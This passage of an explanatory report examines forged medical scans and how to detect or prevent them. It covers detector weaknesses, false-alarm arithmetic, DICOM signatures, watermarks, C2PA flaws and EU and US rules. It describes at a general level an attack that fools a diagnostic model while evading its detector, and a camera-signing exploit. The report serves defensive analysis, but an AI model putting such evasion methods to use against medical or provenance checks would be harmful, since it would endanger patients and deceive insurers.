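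The genuine scans also all came from a single collection, while Mirsky and colleagues edited scans from a different one, so a detector could partly succeed by telling the two collections apart. In a hospital, such a detector might flag genuine scans just because they came from an unfamiliar scanner. The X-ray detector that Shahriyar and colleagues tested had this problem.

### Attackers who know the detector

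In all these tests, the forgeries took no account of the detector. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, examined what happens when the attacker does. They studied five defences against adversarial perturbations. Some of the defences detect perturbed images, and others make the model harder to fool. Against a detector, the attacker can look for a change d that solves two problems at once:

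minimise L(f(x + d), t) + c·S(x + d) over d, subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term pushes the diagnostic model f towards the wrong label t. In the second, S is the detector's suspicion score, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives it. If the attacker can calculate the gradients of both terms, they can search for an image that fools the model and evades the detector at the same time.

The table gives the accuracy of the defended systems on classification tasks:

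| Defence and images | No attack | Original attack | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity in the model, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several models voting, CT slices | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise remover, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra protective layers, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Training on attacks plus a detector, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
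| Training on attacks plus a detector, retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The detector in the first row learns the normal activity in the model's last hidden layer and flags anything far from it. Levy and colleagues steered the activity towards the centre of the normal range. The detector's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0, so it rated every attacked image as more normal than every genuine one. The researchers defeated the noise remover without needing the defended model, by training their own copies and relying on attacks that worked on the copies to work on the original too.

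Levy and colleagues had to substitute other networks in two of the five defences, so those results may not match the originals exactly. None of the five was designed to detect content edits. But the method is not limited to perturbations, and a forger could train a generator against a detector, just as a GAN's generator trains against its discriminator. More recent defences of diagnostic models have also performed poorly, for instance against the diffusion-based attack on chest X-rays.

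Chen and colleagues have released MedForge's code, images and trained detector. They acknowledge that forgers could use these to evade detection, but they did not test this. The CTForensics team tested its detector against blur, cropping, compression and random noise. These changes lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, but none of them was designed to fool the detector.

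A forger with a copy of the detector could also make many versions of an edit and keep one that passes. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of passing, the rate in MedForge's main test, the forger would need about 143 attempts on average. At a 25% chance, the average would be four. Attempts on the same scan would not be fully independent, so some scans might take far longer. However, CT-GAN makes each edit in milliseconds. Levy and colleagues recommend securing the hospital network and using digital signatures instead of relying on such detectors.

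### How many alarms would be real

Because tampering is rare, most of a detector's alarms could be false even when attackers are unsophisticated. If attackers altered one scan in 10,000, a million scans would include 100 altered ones. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 50,000 of the 999,900 genuine scans, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

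In general, if p is the share of scans that are altered, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, improving the sensitivity hardly helps. Raising it from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms per million scans and leave all 50,000 false ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million scans | Share of alarms that are real |
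|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99.3% (MedForge, familiar forgeries) | 0.89% | 8,899 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much work each alarm causes. A hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year would get about 14 false alarms a day at a rate of 5%, and staff would soon ignore them. At 0.1% it would get about two a week, which is manageable if someone only has to compare the file with the copy on the scanner. A hospital would want a rate of 0.01% or lower before it delayed treatment or accused anyone because of an alarm. At 0.01%, about half the alarms would be real if one scan in 10,000 had been altered. But tampering may be much rarer. If one scan in a million had been altered, the same rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real one.

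For CT, the false-positive rate also has to be measured on whole scans. The scans in CT-GAN's blind trial had about 224 slices each. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of single slices, with independent errors, would flag at least one slice in about 20% of genuine scans. Errors on neighbouring slices probably occur together, which would lower this figure, but a detector with a low false-positive rate on slices can still have a high one on scans.

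Existing tests are too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is that low. If a detector flags none of n genuine images, researchers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To establish a rate below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 genuine images with no false alarms, preferably from many hospitals and scanners. MedForge's main test had about 10,000 genuine images and produced 89 false alarms.

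Detectors are more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. Suppose an insurer used the detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate to check only suspicious claims. If one in 20 of those claims contained an altered scan, half of the detector's alarms would be correct.

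## Signatures, watermarks and provenance records

Detection software can only estimate whether an image has been altered. A digital signature allows a more exact check of whether a file still matches the one that a scanner or person signed, however convincing a forgery looks. The DICOM standard has included signatures for more than 20 years, but hospitals appear to make little use of them. Signatures also offer no protection against changes made before signing.

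### One scan from scanner to viewer

Suppose a scanner produces a chest CT slice with 262,144 pixels. Its software puts the pixels and some other details through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one pixel by one unit changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same SHA-256 hash.

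A hash alone would not stop an attacker, who could alter the scan and replace the hash too. The scanner therefore signs the hash h with a private key d, and the viewer checks the signature s with a public key, e and n. In the RSA method that DICOM uses, leaving out some padding, the calculations are:

signing: s = h^d mod n

checking: s^e mod n should equal h

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. In a toy example with n = 55, d = 27 and e = 3, a slice with a hash of 8 gets the signature 2, because 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2. The viewer calculates 2³ mod 55 = 8, which matches the hash. If an attacker changes a pixel and the hash becomes 31, the signature still gives 8, so the check fails. To forge a new signature, the attacker needs a number whose cube mod 55 is 31. Trial and error soon finds 26, but real keys use an n of 600 digits or more, which leaves too many possibilities for today's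 computers to search.

The viewer gets the public key from a certificate, a signed statement of who owns the key. It has to reject certificates from unknown issuers, or an attacker could sign the altered scan with their own key. A failed check shows that something changed, but not which pixel or why. The hospital can then compare the file with the copy on the scanner.

### What DICOM signatures cover

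DICOM (2024) defines several signature profiles, which are sets of rules about what to sign. The creator profile is for the machine that makes the image. A service or installation engineer typically loads the machine's key. The signature covers the pixels, the equipment details and the numbers that identify the image and the examination. Signing is optional, even for a scanner that supports the profile.

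The patient's name is not on the profile's minimum list. An attacker might therefore be able to put another patient's name on an unaltered scan without invalidating the signature, unless the manufacturer chose to sign the name too.

The authorisation profile in DICOM (2026) would usually close this gap. A technologist or doctor approves the image, and the signature covers the pixels and any details that person could check on the screen. A login or smart card identifies the signer. But if someone altered the scan before it reached the technologist, the technologist would sign the altered version.

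These profiles use old cryptography. DICOM (2026) still permits the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. Someone who prepared such a pair in advance might get one file signed and later substitute the other. An outsider could not easily forge a file that matches a scan the hospital had already signed.

In *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a 2026 draft from DICOM's security working group, Zhang, Ge and colleagues propose new profiles that use modern cryptography. They write that most certificate authorities and software no longer support the certificate format that the present profiles require. They have not yet decided how new products should handle decades of old signatures.

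### Encryption in transit

A signature stays with the file and can still be useful years later. TLS, the protocol that protects most websites, secures a scan only while it travels between two computers, not once it is in the archive. The computers agree on temporary secret keys, which the sender uses to encrypt the data and add a check value. An intruder on the network cannot read the scan, and any change makes the check fail. Under the encryption profile in DICOM (2026), the receiver must then drop the connection.

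Poor configuration can also defeat TLS. When Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans in a hospital, they could read one copy even though it was sent over TLS. They don't explain why, but the cause may have been TLS 1.2 settings that check messages for changes without encrypting them. The current DICOM profile forbids those settings.

### What has changed since 2019

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that some PACS suppliers offered signatures but that they had never seen a PACS use them. There appears to be no published survey of how many hospitals sign scans now, but indirect evidence suggests little has changed. In March 2026, Tordjman's team was still recommending signatures at capture as a future safeguard, according to RSNA.

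Huq and Alves report in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that only five of the 3,627 exposed DICOM servers in TrendAI's count, or 0.14%, used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Others may have used encryption on a different port, and hospitals that keep their servers off the internet probably use encryption more often.

Huq and Alves identified DCMTK, a free toolkit, on 44% of the exposed servers. It supports encryption and uses a modern TLS profile by default when someone turns encryption on, so missing software is not the main obstacle. But hospitals also keep old software. Huq and Alves found 321 copies of a 2009 version of one image viewer.

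### Watermarks in the pixels

A watermark is a hidden signal in the image itself, so it can survive when someone exports a scan as an ordinary picture, which normally discards a DICOM signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes fragile watermarks, which mild changes destroy, from robust ones, which survive some changes and attacks.

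A simple fragile watermark uses a secret key to generate one random-looking bit for each pixel. The software makes each pixel value even or odd to match its bit, so no pixel changes by more than one unit. If an attacker replaces a nodule that covers 160 pixels, about 80 of the new pixels will not match their bits, which reveals the edit and its location. The watermark cannot distinguish an attack from routine processing, because resizing or ordinary JPEG compression would also destroy it.

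A robust watermark spreads a weak pattern over the whole image. Let the secret pattern w contain a +1 or −1 for each pixel, and let a be its strength. The software changes each pixel x to x + aw. To find the watermark, it multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern and takes the average:

average of w(x + aw) = average of wx + a

Because w is random, the first term on the right is close to zero, and the result is close to a. If the pixels typically differ from their average by 100 units, the random error across 262,144 pixels is about 100/512, or 0.2 units. A pattern with a strength of one unit would therefore stand out clearly.

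An edit to 160 pixels would disturb only 0.06% of this pattern, so the altered scan would still carry the hospital's watermark. Robust watermarks are therefore better for labelling synthetic images than for proving that a real image is unedited.

A reversible watermark lets software restore the original pixels exactly. One method hides a bit in the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Suppose their values are 104 and 101, so their difference is 3 and their average, rounded down, is 102. To hide a 1, the software doubles the difference and adds 1, giving 7, and changes the pixels to 106 and 99, which keeps the rounded average at 102. A decoder calculates the difference of 7, which is odd, so the hidden bit is 1. Halving 7 and rounding down gives the old difference of 3, which the decoder combines with the average to recover the old pixels. If the hidden bits contain a signed hash of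 the original, the decoder can also check the restored image for tampering. The restored image no longer carries the watermark, so the software has to add it again before sending the image on.

Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks and suggested this might be because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis. This worry seems exaggerated for the fragile watermark in the example, because a change of one unit is less than 0.1% of a 1,500-unit lung display. Robust watermarks may need larger changes, and viewing software without the right decoder would also display the changes made by a reversible watermark. Diagnostic AI might also react to changes that radiologists cannot see, so a hospital would need to test its programs on watermarked scans. Ordinary signatures avoid the problem because they do not change the pixels.

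### C2PA records for photographs

Outside medicine, many technology and media companies support C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA file carries a manifest, a signed set of claims about the image's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The manifest includes a hash of the image, so attaching the manifest to a different image causes a mismatch.

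*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the standard partly to Project Origin, a collaboration between the BBC and Microsoft. Young and colleagues explain that Microsoft's early prototype was meant to show that news reports had reached the audience unaltered. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures using the standard. Adobe's editing software and some image generators also add manifests.

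No trial of C2PA in a hospital appears to have been published. C2PA might suit images that leave the hospital, such as figures in a journal or X-rays in an insurance claim. But screenshots and most uploads remove the manifest, so a missing manifest doesn't show whether an image was altered. A robust watermark can help by carrying an identification number that links to a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues recommend using manifests and watermarks together in this way.

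Independent researchers have found serious weaknesses in C2PA. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the specifications and tested products that check manifests:

- They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking software did not notice.
- They changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. C2PA lets manufacturers leave some data outside the signature for privacy reasons, and the phone had left the location unprotected.
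- An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers blame expired certificates for such failures.

The researchers conclude that C2PA is promising but not yet reliable enough for journalism or legal evidence. Expiry would be a particular problem for hospitals, which may need to compare scans taken many years apart. The weaknesses are in how C2PA uses cryptography, not in the cryptography itself, so the coalition could fix many of them. Version 2.3 of the specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, did not address their remaining concerns.

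### False images with valid signatures

In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture it had not taken, without stealing the key or breaking the encryption. The camera could combine several exposures into one picture, and it signed the result even if one exposure came from another camera, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later used this flaw to get a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

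Nikon suspended its certificate service, but cameras that already held certificates could still sign pictures. It later revoked the certificates, declaring them no longer trustworthy. Golaszewski and colleagues found that, months later, one checking tool still accepted Horshack's picture and another rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. C2PA does not require tools to check for revoked certificates.

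A hospital scanner could fail in the same way. An intruder who controlled its computer could insert a nodule before the software signed the scan. Storing the key in a protected chip would stop the intruder from copying it, but not from using the chip to sign false data. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes that cameras process and sign pictures inside secure hardware and record how they did so. A scanner with a similar design would give an intruder fewer chances to alter the data before it was signed. It would be harder to build than such a camera, because a scanner performs a long reconstruction to turn the X-rays it detects into an image.

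If a thief copied a scanner's signing key, the hospital would have to revoke the key and decide which of the scanner's earlier scans to trust. A certified timestamp from an outside service could show that a signature existed before the theft. DICOM supports these timestamps but does not require them.

Even a perfectly secure device can record a misleading scene, such as when a camera photographs a screen. Someone making a false insurance claim could send a sicker friend to be scanned under the claimant's name, and every signature on the scan would be valid. To prevent this, staff have to check the identity of the person being scanned.

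Signatures are also useless if the viewing software never checks them. If the software treats unsigned scans as normal, an attacker who can delete a signature may not need to forge one. When 60% of a hospital's scans have signatures, a forged scan without one looks like the other 40%. The software could keep a list of machines that always sign and warn the radiologist when one of their scans arrives unsigned. That would protect scans from new machines while the hospital still had old ones that don't sign.

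Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine image appear synthetic. For example, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that software labels it as AI-modified. The researchers recommend showing viewers which parts of the image were edited.

### Following a scan through several changes

A simple signature also fails after legitimate processing. Suppose an AI system reconstructs a CT slice, the PACS shrinks it to 256 by 256 pixels, and a diagnostic program draws a circle on it. Each step produces new pixels with a new hash, so a signature on an earlier version cannot verify a later one.

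To keep the history, each system has to sign a record of what it received, what it did and what it produced:

| Step | Hash of the input | Hash of the output | Who signs the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the patient | None | A (raw measurements) | Scanner |
| Reconstruct the image with AI | A | B (512-by-512 image) | Reconstruction computer |
| Shrink the image | B | C (256-by-256 image) | PACS |
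| Draw a circle | C | D (annotated image) | Diagnostic program |

The viewer checks that the image on the screen has hash D, that each signature is valid and that each step's input matches the previous step's output. If an intruder added a nodule after the PACS had shrunk the image, the diagnostic program would record an input hash that didn't match the PACS's output hash.

The chain does not prove that each system performed the step it recorded. An intruder who controlled the PACS could add a nodule and sign the result as an ordinary resized image. Detecting this would require shrinking the 512-by-512 image again and comparing the hashes, so the hospital would need to keep that image. The chain also cannot show whether the AI reconstruction added a false detail, but it does identify the reconstruction software and the measurements used, which would help an investigator repeat the reconstruction.

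DICOM handles changes more simply. Under DICOM (2022), a system that forwards a scan removes any signatures that format changes may have invalidated, then signs the parts it could verify when the scan arrived. The radiologist's viewer may therefore have to rely on the PACS's signature instead of the scanner's. According to Zhang and colleagues' draft, a signature can also break when software divides compressed pixel data into different blocks, even though the picture stays the same. Hospitals can store annotations separately so that adding them doesn't alter the signed pixels.

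### The rules in force

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Before selling one, a manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. It must also have procedures, including updates, to keep the device reasonably secure. The law does not specifically require scanners to sign images, and it applies to older machines only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new FDA application. Zhang and colleagues cite the FDA's cybersecurity guidance as one reason for modernising DICOM's signatures.

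Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). According to the same article, officials are still drafting common technical standards for the marks.

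The duty will probably not affect most hospital scans. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that the Commission's guidelines give technical processing and reconstruction of images within medical devices as examples of exempt editing. A scanner that uses AI to reconstruct images would therefore not have to mark them as synthetic. The exemption is sensible because a mark on every scan would not show radiologists which details were false. But the Act's marking rule therefore does not help against the false structures that reconstruction networks sometimes create.

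The rule may help insurers more. If a claimant fakes a fracture with a commercial image generator, the insurer's software might find the mark. But the absence of a mark is not evidence that an X-ray is real. A claimant could remove a weak mark or use software that adds none, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that providers do not have to mark content already in circulation before 2 August.

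### Whether signatures should be compulsory

The calculations themselves take little computing time. An ordinary processor can hash a large lung scan of 157 million voxels, or about 314 megabytes, in roughly a second. A signature and certificate might add two kilobytes to each half-megabyte slice, or about 0.4%.

Managing the keys would cost much more. Someone has to issue a certificate for each scanner, renew it, revoke it after a theft and configure every viewer to trust the right certificates. DICOM leaves these arrangements to each site. A commenter on Schneier's blog post about CT-GAN pointed out that manufacturers cannot do this alone, because the hospital has to supply part of the key system. Small clinics may not have staff who can run such a system.

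The other large cost is replacing old scanners, which would be hard to justify just to add signatures if the scanners still work. A hospital could instead put a small computer beside each scanner to sign images as they leave it, but these signatures would not reveal changes made inside the scanner.

Routine processing would also break some signatures and cause false alarms, but staff could usually identify these by comparing the file with the original. The viewer should warn the radiologist and still display the scan, since a doctor treating a stroke cannot wait for an investigation.

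The best argument against compulsory signing is that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an intruder altering a patient's scan, while ransomware regularly disrupts hospitals. Money spent on signatures couldn't go to software updates, backups and access controls, which protect against both threats. A mandate could also lock hospitals into DICOM's outdated profiles if it began before the working group finished its revision. Doctors might also trust a valid signature too much.

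The main argument for requiring signatures by law is that voluntary adoption has failed. A hospital that pays for signing scanners gains little if its viewing software doesn't check signatures, and a manufacturer has little reason to build checks that customers don't request. A legal requirement would give everyone the same deadline. Checking signatures would also reveal alterations made in the archive that radiologists and detection software both miss, such as the removal of a tumour with CT-GAN.

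On balance, the case for requiring signatures is strong for new equipment and weak for old. Once DICOM has modern signature profiles, regulators could require new scanners to sign images and new viewers to check the signatures. They could let hospitals keep older machines until they replace them. Encryption should come sooner, because many products already support it and it also protects patients' privacy.

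Insurers and drug trial sponsors could adopt signatures earlier, since their decisions are rarely urgent. An insurer could accept a signed file directly from the hospital and ask for more evidence if it receives a screenshot or an unsigned copy.
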